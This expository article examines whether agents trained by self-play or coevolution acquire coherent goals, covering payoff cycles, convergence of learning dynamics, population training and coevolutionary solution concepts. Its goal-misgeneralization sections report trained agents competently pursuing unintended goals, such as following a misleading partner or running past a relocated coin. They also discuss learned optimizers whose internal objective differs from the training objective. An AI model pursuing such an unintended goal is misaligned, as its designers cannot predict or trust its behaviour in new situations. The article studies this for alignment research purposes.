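# Whether agents trained against shifting opponents acquire coherent goals

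## What would it mean for an agent trained by self-play to have a goal?

Self-play trains an agent at a game by having it play current or past copies of itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers developed in 1992, as an early example. A later one is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go. The opponents improve as the agent does, so the standard it has to meet keeps changing. That makes it hard to say what goal the trained agent has, if any. It might aim to win in general, or to beat the particular opponents it met in training, or it might have nothing that deserves to be called a goal.

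### Policies, rewards and opponents

An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives numerical rewards that depend on its actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines the optimal policy as the one that maximizes this expected sum. As long as the environment stays the same, the expected sum gives each policy a single score, and training is a search for policies with higher scores.

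This no longer holds once there is a second player. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game is zero-sum because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A policy here is three probabilities, one per move. If the opponent plays rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each, then paper averages 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points per round, rock averages 0, and scissors averages −0.4. The best response, meaning the policy that scores highest on average against a fixed opponent, is therefore to play paper every time. That same policy loses every round against an opponent who always plays scissors, so we can't say how good it is without specifying the opponent.

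Game theorists deal with this through solution concepts, which are rules for deciding which policies count as solutions. The best known is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3, and both then earn zero on average.

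In the simplest form of self-play, the agent plays against its current self. Many systems use a pool of older selves instead. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robots to box, fence and play air hockey, and saves a copy of the policy every 2,000 updates. The latest copy is the opponent with probability between 0.6 and 0.8; otherwise the algorithm picks evenly among the older ones.

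Population-based training trains many agents at once. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a procedure in which an agent that has trained for long enough can copy the best performer's network weights and training settings, after which the algorithm randomly alters the settings. In games, members of the population often play against each other. A league also stores past and specialist agents and draws training opponents from them. DeepMind built one for AlphaStar, its agent for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that this league produced almost 900 distinct players over 44 days.

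### A fixed rule and a moving target

If the opponent's policy never changes, the second player can disappear from the mathematics. Write s for the current state of the game, a for the agent's action, b for the opponent's action and μ for the opponent's policy. Let P be the game's own rule for what happens next. Averaging over the opponent's possible actions gives a new rule that mentions only the agent:

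P̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The rewards average in the same way. Rho and colleagues point out that this leaves an ordinary single-agent problem, with the opponent's policy μ built into the environment. The problem changes whenever μ does, and self-play keeps replacing μ, so an agent that plays against its current self faces what they call "a continuously moving training objective".

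Let J(π, μ) be the expected reward of policy π against opponent μ. The rule "win" fixes J, but training adjusts π to increase J(π, μ) for the current opponent μ. Always-paper earns 0.4 against the opponent who favors rock, 0 once self-play has made the opponent always-paper too, and −1 once the opponent has switched to scissors. Its reward changes even though the policy and the rules stay the same. DeepMind describes an agent cycling from rock to paper to scissors and back as "chasing its tail".

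Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, treat each opponent as defining its own objective function, so self-play trains an agent on a sequence of objectives. If a single strength score settled every match, the same policy would maximize every function, and changing the objective would do little harm. But in cyclic games such as rock-paper-scissors, they write, "we want agents to increase in strength, but against whom is unclear".

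In the AlphaStar league, the choice of opponents can by itself change how an agent learns to play. The league's agents differ mainly in how the training procedure picks their opponents. Main agents play the whole league, with extra games against the agents that beat them most often. Main exploiters play only the current main agents. Both kinds train to win their matches, but main agents become all-round players, while exploiters, according to Vinyals and colleagues, may quickly find specialist strategies that a counterattack could defeat.

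Biologists call this situation frequency-dependent selection, in which the fitness of a type depends on how common the other types are. As Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) write in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, the population "changes the fitness landscape as it moves over it". The classic example is the sex ratio, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces to R. A. Fisher. Males have higher fitness than females when females are plentiful, and lower fitness when females are scarce. This kind of selection can even reduce the population's average fitness, a result that *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* credits to Sewall Wright.

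### Reward, convergence and pursuit

"The agent's goal is to win" can describe what training rewards, where training converges, or what the finished policy pursues. These can differ, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

What training rewards is the easiest level to establish, because the designers wrote it down. It is rarely just winning, though. AlphaStar's training also penalized the agent for straying from a policy learned from human games, and in some games rewarded it for following a particular human strategy. The distribution of opponents is also part of this level, because J is undefined without one.

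Where training settles, if anywhere, depends on the process. Murphy reports that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess, where players take turns and see everything. In other games, including rock-paper-scissors, where players move simultaneously, it may oscillate and leave behind policies that are easy to exploit. In an older procedure called fictitious play, each player best-responds to the average of the other's past behavior. The players' average behavior converges to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, though their latest policies can keep cycling. Evolutionary biologists use a stricter test than Nash equilibrium, which is whether a strategy can resist a small group of invaders playing something else. No strategy in rock-paper-scissors passes that test.

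Suppose training does settle on playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Every reward was for winning, yet the resulting policy only breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who always plays rock. It would be odd to describe that policy as pursuing victory, since it doesn't switch to always playing paper, which would beat that opponent every time.

What the finished policy pursues is a separate question, and the hardest of the three to settle. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what training has shaped a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, though the cap itself does no searching. The paper calls the criterion used in training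 the base objective. Some trained networks might also run a search of their own, scoring possible plans against an objective represented inside the network, which is called the mesa-objective. The behavioral objective is the one an ideal observer would infer from the system's behavior alone. Once training stops, the system's actions depend only on the network, not on the base objective.

### Three candidate answers

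Any behavior fits some objective. Hubinger and colleagues note that one can always write down "1 if the system does what it in fact does, 0 otherwise", and even a brick scores perfectly on that objective. But an observer can't use it to predict what the system will do. Here, a *coherent goal* therefore means a single objective that predicts an agent's behavior across opponents and situations, including ones not used to choose the objective. The agent's network doesn't have to represent the goal. This definition leaves open how to measure predictive success formally.

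The candidate answers are easiest to tell apart in a longer match. Suppose the agent plays a hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one opponent and can see all earlier moves. In training, every opponent tended to repeat a move that had just won, and the agent learned to counter the repeat, so after losing to rock it plays paper. It now faces a newcomer who expects this. After winning with rock, the newcomer plays scissors to beat the agent's paper, and after winning with scissors, the newcomer plays paper to beat the agent's rock.

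One possibility is that the policy pursues winning against anyone. For any opponent μ, met or unmet, it then acts to raise J(π, μ) as far as its observations allow. This predicts a few lost rounds, after which the agent drops the counter and starts playing rock in reply to the expected scissors. (There is a more cautious reading, on which the policy maximizes its result against the worst possible opponent. That predicts the even mixture against everybody.)

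Another possibility is that the policy's goal is to beat the opponents it met in training. Its objective is then a sum of J(π, μ₁), J(π, μ₂) and so on, weighted by how often it met each opponent. This predicts that the agent will use skills suited to its old opponents against the newcomer, countering repeats that never come and losing round after round. It also predicts that the agent will beat a newcomer who resembles the old opponents. This is still a coherent goal by the definition above, but it is narrower than what most people mean when they say that a program plays to win.

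The remaining answer is that the agent has a mix of heuristics with no unifying objective. It might have one habit for opening moves, another for ties, and another for the round after a loss, each of which survived because it happened to work. Hubinger and colleagues describe most organisms, such as plants, this way. They carry out heuristics that evolution selected, but they aren't "trying" to achieve anything. How well such an agent does against a new opponent depends on whether the habits that opponent triggers suit the situation, or misfire or work against each other. Predicting this requires knowing the agent's habits.

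Playing the newcomer in the example cannot separate the last two answers, because a habit of countering repeats loses in the same way as a policy bent on beating its old opponents. It would help to forbid the agent to play paper and have it face an old opponent who has just won with rock. A policy that pursues a good result against that opponent should play rock and take the tie, whereas the habit "answer rock with paper" doesn't specify another move.

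Real agents may fall between these cases. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples in a small grid world while avoiding monsters, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, after which shields were useless. It still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but it didn't favor shields as strongly as "always prefer shields" would predict. Its behavior fell between two goals that training had given it little reason to distinguish.

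### Losing from lack of skill, or from pursuing something else

An agent that loses to an unfamiliar opponent may simply have played badly, so the loss alone does not show that it was pursuing something other than a win. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the term capability misgeneralization for a policy that acts incompetently in new conditions, and goal misgeneralization for one that competently advances a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provides a standard illustration of the second. An agent was trained on a platform video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles, generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. If it had fallen into the first pit instead, we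 could not have told from that failure what it was running toward.

Shah and colleagues turn this into a criterion. A model is capable of a task if it can be tuned to do the task well with little training compared with learning it from scratch. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, the behavior can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent is capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behavior there is inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with some other goal. They call the definition of capability provisional, and how much tuning counts as "a little" is open to interpretation.

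Their main example involves a partner instead of an opponent, but it is close to the case of the newcomer. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert bot accompanied it and took the correct route. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong route. The agent followed it anyway, navigating the obstacles easily and collecting repeated penalties, although it could observe its past rewards. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Unlike the upside-down agent, the agent with the wrong guide remained competent, and "follow your partner" predicted its behavior far better than "visit the spheres in order".

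In self-play, the criterion distinguishes three kinds of defeat. If the agent needs about as much training to beat the new opponent as a beginner would, it lacked the skill, and the loss leaves the question of its goal open. If a little tuning is enough, and its play before tuning is well explained as an attempt to beat its old opponents, the narrower goal is the better description. If a little tuning is enough but the earlier play fits no objective that the observer can state, that favors the mix of heuristics, though only weakly, since the observer may have failed to think of the right objective. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If an agent plans ahead, a more accurate model of how the game unfolds should prevent many losses caused by incompetence, but, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues, the same improvement can make matters worse when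 the agent is planning toward the wrong goal.

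## Does self-play steadily increase any single quantity?

In some games, every improvement against the latest opponent also makes the agent stronger on a common scale. Training then increases the same quantity whoever the opponent is, so shifting opponents matter little. A few games have nothing like such a scale, and most lie in between.

### Games in which every win is progress

Let φ(v, w) be the result that agent v can expect against agent w, where v and w might be two versions of the same neural network. A convenient choice is v's probability of winning minus one half, counting a draw as half a win. This function is antisymmetric, which means that swapping the players flips its sign:

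φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v)

An agent therefore scores zero against an exact copy of itself, and v beats w whenever φ(v, w) is positive.

Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if there is a rating f such that every result is a difference in ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

Suppose self-play in a transitive game replaces agent v₁ with an agent v₂ that beats it. Then v₂ has a higher rating, f(v₂) > f(v₁). If v₃ beats v₂, its rating is higher still, so it also beats v₁. Self-play in a transitive game is therefore ordinary optimization of f, even if nobody writes f down. Like any optimization, it can get stuck at an agent that small changes don't improve.

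The best agent in such a game is the same whichever opponent it trains against, because subtracting f(w) doesn't change which v scores highest. A policy that does as well as possible against its training opponents therefore also does as well as possible against all others, so match results can't show whether the agent's goal is to do well against its training opponents or against every opponent.

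The choice of opponent affects how fast an agent learns. In the model behind chess's Elo ratings, agent v beats agent w with probability 1/(1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))), where f is an agent's rating and α is a positive constant. Against a much weaker opponent, this probability is close to 1, so a small improvement barely changes it and the training algorithm gets almost no signal to learn from. Against a copy of itself, the agent starts at a probability of one half, where the curve is steepest, so self-play works well for games that fit this model.

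### Games in which wins lead nowhere

At the other extreme are cyclic games, in which every agent's results average out to zero over all possible opponents. Any win somewhere comes with losses elsewhere. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game. Its agents are the points of a disc centered on the origin, and the payoff is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

This equals the product of the two agents' distances from the center and the sine of the counterclockwise angle from v to w. So an agent beats any opponent less than half a turn counterclockwise from it and loses to any opponent less than half a turn clockwise. Three agents spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle around the center form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. An agent at the center ties with everyone.

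If an agent starts at the edge of the disc and self-play moves it 10 degrees clockwise each round, every new version beats the one before. For the first 17 rounds it also beats the original agent, which looks like progress. It ties with the original in round 18, when it is halfway around, then loses to the original from round 19 to round 35 and returns to its starting point in round 36. Its average result against agents across the whole disc is zero throughout.

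A designer who checked each version only against its predecessor would see 36 improvements in a row. Testing new versions against older ones would expose the problem, but only if the designer had kept copies from far enough back.

### Splitting a game into two parts

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any antisymmetric game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. Each agent v has a rating f(v), which is the average of its results φ(v, w) against all agents w. The transitive part is the difference in ratings, f(v) − f(w). The cyclic part is the remainder, φ(v, w) − (f(v) − f(w)), which averages to zero for every agent.

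Suppose agent A beats B by 7 points, B beats C by 7, and C beats A by 1. If each agent's rating is its average margin against all three agents, counting zero against itself, then A is rated 2, B is rated 0 and C is rated −2. The differences between these ratings predict that A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2 and A beats C by 4. Subtracting these predictions from the actual margins leaves a pure rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 5.

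Self-play can lower the average rating in this game. Only C beats A, so training that starts at A moves to C, and the average rating falls from 2 to −2. The next two steps lead to B and then back to A, and each raises the rating by 2. At every step, including the first, the new agent beats the one it replaces.

The split depends on which agents are averaged and how much weight each one gets. If C counts eight times as much as A or B, B's rating becomes 4.9 and A's becomes −0.1, though no result between any two agents has changed. A cycle can also go unnoticed when some of its agents are missing, just as someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better.

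### Two paths that circle

The motion itself is easiest to follow in rock-paper-scissors. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, study the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. It is also the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, a widely used learning algorithm, so the shares can just as well be one learner's probabilities. Call the shares r, p and s. The average payoff is zero, because the population is playing against itself, and the equations are

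dr/dt = r(s − p), dp/dt = p(r − s), ds/dt = s(p − r)

At a mix of 0.5 rock, 0.3 paper and 0.2 scissors, rock's share shrinks at a rate of 0.05, paper's grows at 0.09 and scissors' shrinks at 0.04. Paper grows because rock is common. As paper spreads, scissors starts to do well, and then rock does again.

The product of the shares never changes, because its relative growth rate is the sum of the three individual ones, (s − p) + (r − s) + (p − r), which is zero. It stays at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. The mix therefore can't reach the equilibrium of one third each, where the product would be 1/27, or about 0.037, and it can't converge to a single move, where the product would be zero. It follows a closed loop, with each share moving between about 0.18 and 0.52. Boone and Piliouras show the same result using divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which stays constant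 between the equilibrium and the current mix.

Over a full loop, however, all three shares average exactly one third, although the population may never have played that mix. Rock's relative growth rate is s − p, and rock ends the loop at its original share, so s and p must have been equal on average. The same reasoning applies to the other two moves, so all three averages are equal.

Boone and Piliouras also add a fourth move, "Fork", which loses by 10 to each of the other three. Fork always dies out, but learning may make no further progress after that. When all four moves start at one quarter, the remaining shares settle at the equilibrium, but from (3/16, 5/16, 1/4, 1/4) the shares end up circling it.

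Learning in small jumps instead of continuously makes things worse. Let one player choose a number x to make xy large, while the other chooses y to make xy small. The equilibrium is (0, 0), where neither player can gain by moving alone. If both follow their gradients at the same time with a step of 0.1, the update is

x ← x + 0.1y, y ← y − 0.1x

The squares of the new values sum to 1.01(x² + y²), so the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of √1.01, about 1.005, at every step. After 100 steps the players have circled the equilibrium a little more than one and a half times and are 1.64 times as far from it as when they began. A smaller step slows the outward drift without stopping it. In the continuous-time limit the path is a circle, and *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that such paths stay bounded and keep returning near their start even when the payoffs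 vary periodically.

In the disc game, a self-play agent with coordinates x and y makes exactly this update when it follows the gradient of its result against its own current copy. The same rotation causes trouble in training adversarial image generators.

### What does converge

In fictitious play, the players' average behavior reaches equilibrium, though their round-by-round play may not. The same is true of a much larger family of learning rules, called no-regret rules. A player's regret is how much more per round the best single fixed strategy would have earned against the same opponents than the player did. A no-regret rule drives this difference to zero or below, however the opponent behaves.

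This leads to equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose each player's regret is at most ε. Then player 1's best reply to player 2's average strategy earns at most ε more than player 1 actually earned. Likewise, player 2's best reply to player 1's average strategy leaves player 1 with at most ε less than it actually earned. If both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching, so the pair of averages approaches a Nash equilibrium as ε shrinks.

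Actual play need not settle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, analyze a family of no-regret rules in continuous time. Each player picks the mix with the highest total past payoff, minus a penalty that keeps the choice from being too abrupt. Regret falls very quickly, in proportion to 1/t. Yet if the game has an equilibrium that uses every move, almost every path returns infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to its start, whichever penalty the players use. Mertikopoulos and colleagues find that the latest strategies can converge only if the game has a unique equilibrium in which nobody randomizes.

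These results depend on their assumptions. The argument about averages relies on the game being zero-sum, because both players' regrets must refer to the same payoff. In general games, as Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out, no-regret play guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium, which can consist entirely of moves that always do worse than some alternative. The usual no-regret guarantees also require steps that shrink over time. If players in the game xy start at distance 1 from the equilibrium and use a constant step of 0.1, their average position is only 0.26 from the equilibrium after 100 steps. By step 1,000, their latest position is about 145 away, which pulls the average out to about 1.45.

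The average policy is also difficult to use in practice, because a program would have to keep its old networks and draw one at random for each match. Averaging the networks' weights generally produces a different policy. Savcı (2026) notes in *GARIP* that people who train large networks usually keep the last one, so they want the last policy to converge.

One way to achieve this is to pull each player toward a reference policy. In the game xy, let the reference be (1, 0) and make the pull as strong as the game's own gradient:

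x ← x + 0.1(y − (x − 1)), y ← y + 0.1(−x − y)

The players now spiral inward, but they stop short of the equilibrium at (0.5, −0.5), where the pull and the gradient cancel. Magnetic mirror descent also keeps its reference fixed, so it converges to the equilibrium of a modified game and reaches the true one only if the pull is weakened over time. Another solution is to move the reference. If the players adopt (0.5, −0.5) as their new reference, they settle at (0, −0.5), and each further reset reduces their distance from the equilibrium by a factor of √2. Ten resets leave about 3% of the original distance. DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, uses a method of this type called R-NaD, which periodically makes the current policy its new reference.

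Savcı's method, GARIP, uses a running average of past policies as the reference. The proof of convergence applies only when play begins near an equilibrium that uses every move and the steps are small. Convergence from any starting point is a conjecture. Savcı also found that the method can fail if the pull toward this average is too strong, because the policy and the average become the same before they reach the equilibrium, and learning stalls. These results don't guarantee convergence for large neural networks.

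A population of policies can also improve steadily when its individual members don't. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keeps every policy it has trained. In each round, it computes an equilibrium among them and adds a best response to that equilibrium. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture of stored policies never increases from round to round, and that it reaches zero after finitely many rounds in a finite game. This guarantee applies only to the collection as a whole. The equilibrium that PSRO computes among its stored policies can still become more exploitable along the way, and the newest policy may be poor by itself.

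### Where plain self-play cycles in practice

Savcı compares these methods in games with and without apparent cycling. In small games defined by a payoff table, the score is the exact amount that best-responding opponents could gain against the final policies, summed over both players. After 5,000 steps of rock-paper-scissors, plain self-play scored 1.999, nearly as bad as always playing the same move, which scores 2, the worst possible. GARIP scored 0.0003. At default settings on random games with ten moves per player, plain self-play scored 2.522, the fixed reference 0.121, the snapshots 0.094 and GARIP 0.0028. Tuning the snapshot method brought it level with GARIP.

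Exact calculation isn't feasible for the neural networks that played board games, so Savcı froze each trained policy, trained a new opponent to beat it, and recorded how often that opponent won. A lower win rate means the policy is harder to exploit.

| Game | Plain self-play | Fixed reference | Snapshots (R-NaD) | Running average (GARIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
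| Othello | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Animal Shogi | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Hex (11 × 11) | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Moving references helped a great deal in Connect Four and Othello but did harm in Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess played on a three-by-four board. In Animal Shogi, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit and beat GARIP's policy head to head, winning 59% of games to 40%. Savcı argues that self-play doesn't cycle in this game, so holding the policy back only slows it down. The learning curves fit that account. The fresh opponent's win rate against plain self-play fell from 0.52 to 0.35 to 0.28 as training went on, whereas in Connect Four it fell only from 0.90 to 0.82.

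A flat curve is weak evidence of a cycle, however. The curve was also flat in Hex, where Savcı attributes it to a learner too weak for the game. Matches between saved copies would be a more direct test, since they could show a later version losing to an earlier one that its predecessors had beaten. Connect Four and Othello are games of perfect information, so the players always have an equilibrium without randomizing, and the convergence result that Murphy reports covers both games. If self-play does cycle in them, part of the cause must be that the networks learn imperfectly from a limited number of games. Still, the experiments show that plain self-play, on the computing budgets most people have, often ends with a policy that a newcomer can learn to beat.

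Moving references can also fail, because a reference that lags too far behind pulls the policy back toward outdated play. In the Coin Game, a simple two-player collecting game, R-NaD ended with an exploitable policy in none of 40 runs when it took a snapshot every 100 updates, but in 25% of runs when it took one every 200 updates and 55% when it took one every 800. GARIP failed in 75% of runs at its slowest averaging rate. Across all the settings tested, the two methods failed about equally often.

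### The spinning top

Although cycles are easy to construct, self-play has produced very strong players of chess and Go. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. It proposes that the games people enjoy share a shape when their strategies are arranged from weakest at the bottom to strongest at the top, with the width at each height showing how much cycling occurs among strategies of that strength. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everyone, wide in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another, and narrow again near the top, where skill decides most games. If a game has this shape, an agent can keep improving instead of cycling if it starts high enough or trains against enough different opponents to cover the wide part.

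Czarnecki and colleagues prove that enormous numbers of cycles exist. If each player can send n bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible, then any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies occurs somewhere in the game. In the construction, each strategy uses its opening moves to spell out an identification number. Both players then look up their numbers in a shared table and play on to the result listed there. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000, which gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that no person would play like this. Every loss among these strategies is deliberate. The theorem establishes that long cycles exist, but not that they become less common among strong players.

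The experimental evidence in "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" comes from nine games. For eight of them, the researchers built about 1,000 agents per game from search programs of varying depth, including some that tried to lose. For the ninth, StarCraft II, they used agents from the AlphaStar league. To measure the width at each skill level, they found an equilibrium mixture of all the agents, set aside the agents it used as the top layer, and repeated the process with the rest. The layers were largest in the middle and smaller toward the top and bottom. They then simulated training with populations of different sizes, always replacing the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, while those above a critical size reached the strongest agents in almost every game. This would help explain why designers train agents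 against pools and leagues of opponents.

The evidence has gaps. Most of the boards were tiny, such as Go on three by three or four by four points. The way the agents were made may also have reduced the variety among the strongest ones. The program moved at random when its depth-limited search didn't reach the end of the game, and different random seeds produced different agents. Deep searches on a tiny board usually do reach the end, so the strongest searchers would tend to play alike whatever their seeds, and the researchers removed duplicates. Czarnecki and colleagues point out a different problem with the StarCraft data. Later agents in the league had trained to beat earlier ones, so the early agents seem to lose to everybody.

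Some games don't have this shape. In Colonel Blotto, where players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, the layers keep growing as play gets stronger, because a strong player has to be unpredictable about which battlefield gets the most forces. Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, looks similar. In the disc game, no population size prevented cycling.

The worry about artificial agents doesn't apply to records of human play. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used more than a billion online games to measure cycling in two ways, by the size of the equilibrium layers and by the number of three-way cycles. Both measures peaked at middling ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Sanjaya and colleagues also suggest that cycles hold players back, since the peak coincides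 with the ratings of 1300 to 1700 where most players are. That doesn't establish a cause, because a crowded range of ratings might simply contain more styles. Human records also cover only the ways people play. An opponent trained to exploit a particular program can play unlike any human, and superhuman Go programs have lost to such opponents.

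## What do coevolutionary algorithms search for when fitness depends on the opponents?

If self-play doesn't steadily increase any single quantity, the designer has to decide what the search should find. Researchers in evolutionary computation faced this problem decades before AlphaStar. Their algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the fitter ones with random changes, and discard the rest. In coevolution, a candidate's fitness depends on other evolving individuals. Edwin de Jong points out in *The challenge of accurate evaluation* that self-play is a special case of coevolution.

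### Sorting networks and their parasites

A sorting network is a fixed list of steps for putting numbers in order. Each step, called an exchange, compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) looked for short networks that sort 16 numbers. The best network then known used 60 exchanges.

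Hillis first evolved a population of 65,536 sorting networks for up to 5,000 generations, scoring each one by the share of sample inputs it sorted correctly. The best network needed 65 exchanges. The population tended to get stuck on a reasonable design that small changes didn't improve. The tests were also too easy. After a few generations, almost every viable network passed most of them, so the scores barely distinguished better networks from worse ones.

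Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each member of a second population, the "parasites", was a group of 10 to 20 test inputs, and its fitness was the number of those inputs that a neighboring network failed to sort. When many networks shared a flaw, inputs that exposed it spread, and the networks that had it became less common. The best network from these runs used 61 exchanges. Hillis had started every network with the 32 exchanges that open most of the shortest known designs, so the search didn't begin from scratch.

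### Subjective and objective fitness

A network's subjective fitness is its score against its current parasites. Its objective fitness is its score against a fixed standard, such as every possible test. The two can differ greatly. A network that fails on only one input in a thousand has high objective fitness, but its subjective fitness is zero if its parasites contain only inputs it fails on.

Objective fitness is easy to calculate for sorting networks. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones also sorts every other sequence, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests are enough for 16 inputs. Most games have too many possible opponents to test a candidate against all of them. In *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, Yo and de Jong (2019) therefore chose a problem small enough to run every test, and measured how closely subjective fitness tracked objective fitness under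 four scoring methods. Their results favored combining a candidate's average score with a measure of how informative the tests were.

De Jong and Jordan Pollack proved that, for any given set of candidates, some limited set of opponents provides exactly the same information as the full set of opponents. For instance, de Jong reports that in a tiny version of the matchstick game Nim, the nine distinct opponent strategies reduce to two underlying dimensions of skill. But the right opponents depend on the candidates, so they have to change as the candidates do, and changing the opponents doesn't by itself guarantee progress.

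### How coevolution fails

Service (2008), in *Co-optimization*, lists four common problems: disengagement, overspecialization, cycling and inaccurate evaluation. The last can cause some of the others. Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack designed games in which these failures are easy to see because the players are just numbers. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) uses their term for such models, "minimal substrates".

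In the simplest game, each individual is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. Objective fitness is the number itself, and subjective fitness is the share of current opponents that it beats. Suppose one population has reached the sixties while its opponents are still in the twenties. Every member of the stronger population now beats every member of the weaker one. A 29 scores the same as a 21, and a 69 the same as a 61, so selection can't favor higher numbers in either population. This loss of selection pressure is called disengagement. If mutations lower numbers more often than they raise them, both populations will drift downward without any change in their scores.

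Overspecialization can occur only when a game involves more than one kind of skill. In a related game from de Jong's *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* (2004), each individual is a list of numbers, and a candidate is compared with a test only in the position where the test's number is highest. If the tests are (70, 10) and (75, 20), the candidate (80, 5) passes both and (60, 60) fails both. Selection therefore favors (80, 5), even though it would fail the weak test (0, 10). Pagie and Mitchell found evidence of a similar problem in coevolved strategies. Exploiting weaknesses helps coevolution work, but it can also make the strategies less general.

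Cycling appears in Watson and Pollack's intransitive numbers game, where each player is a pair of numbers. The game compares two players in the position where their numbers are closest, and the higher number wins. So (50, 20) beats (40, 50), (35, 30) beats (50, 20), and (40, 50) beats (35, 30). If each winner replaces the player it beat, the sum of the pair goes from 90 to 70 to 65 and back to 90.

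### Choosing a solution concept

In all of these cases, the algorithm keeps selecting whichever individuals are fitter against their current opponents, which doesn't define a target. Sevan Ficici's 2004 doctoral thesis on solution concepts in coevolution addresses this problem. The designer must specify a solution concept, which sets what form a solution takes, such as an individual, a set or a mixture, and which things of that form count as solutions. Service reports a suggestion that many of the failures arise because an algorithm implements a different solution concept from the one its designer wanted.

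To see how much the choice matters, suppose that there are three candidates and three tests:

| Candidate | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.67 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

G(c, t) is candidate c's score on test t. Under the most demanding solution concept, simultaneous maximization of all tests, c is a solution only if G(c, t) ≥ G(c′, t) for every rival c′ and every test t. No candidate qualifies here, because A is best on tests 1 and 2 but C is best on test 3.

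Under maximum expected utility, the solution is the candidate with the highest weighted average score, Σ p(t)G(c, t), where p(t) is the weight of test t. With equal weights, that candidate is A, and if the tests are pass or fail, it is the candidate that passes the most. Service describes maximum expected utility, with equal or unequal weights, as one of the concepts coevolution researchers use most often.

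The weights can change the answer, though. If test 3 has weight w and the other two share the rest equally, A averages 10(1 − w) and C averages 3 + 6w, so C overtakes A once w exceeds 7/16. An ordinary coevolutionary algorithm averages over the tests in the current population, so the weights change as the tests evolve. If most candidates are copies of A, test 3 will spread because A does badly on it, and C will then become the fittest candidate.

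A designer who wants the best worst case looks for the candidate with the highest minimum score, min over t of G(c, t). This picks B, which never scores below 4.

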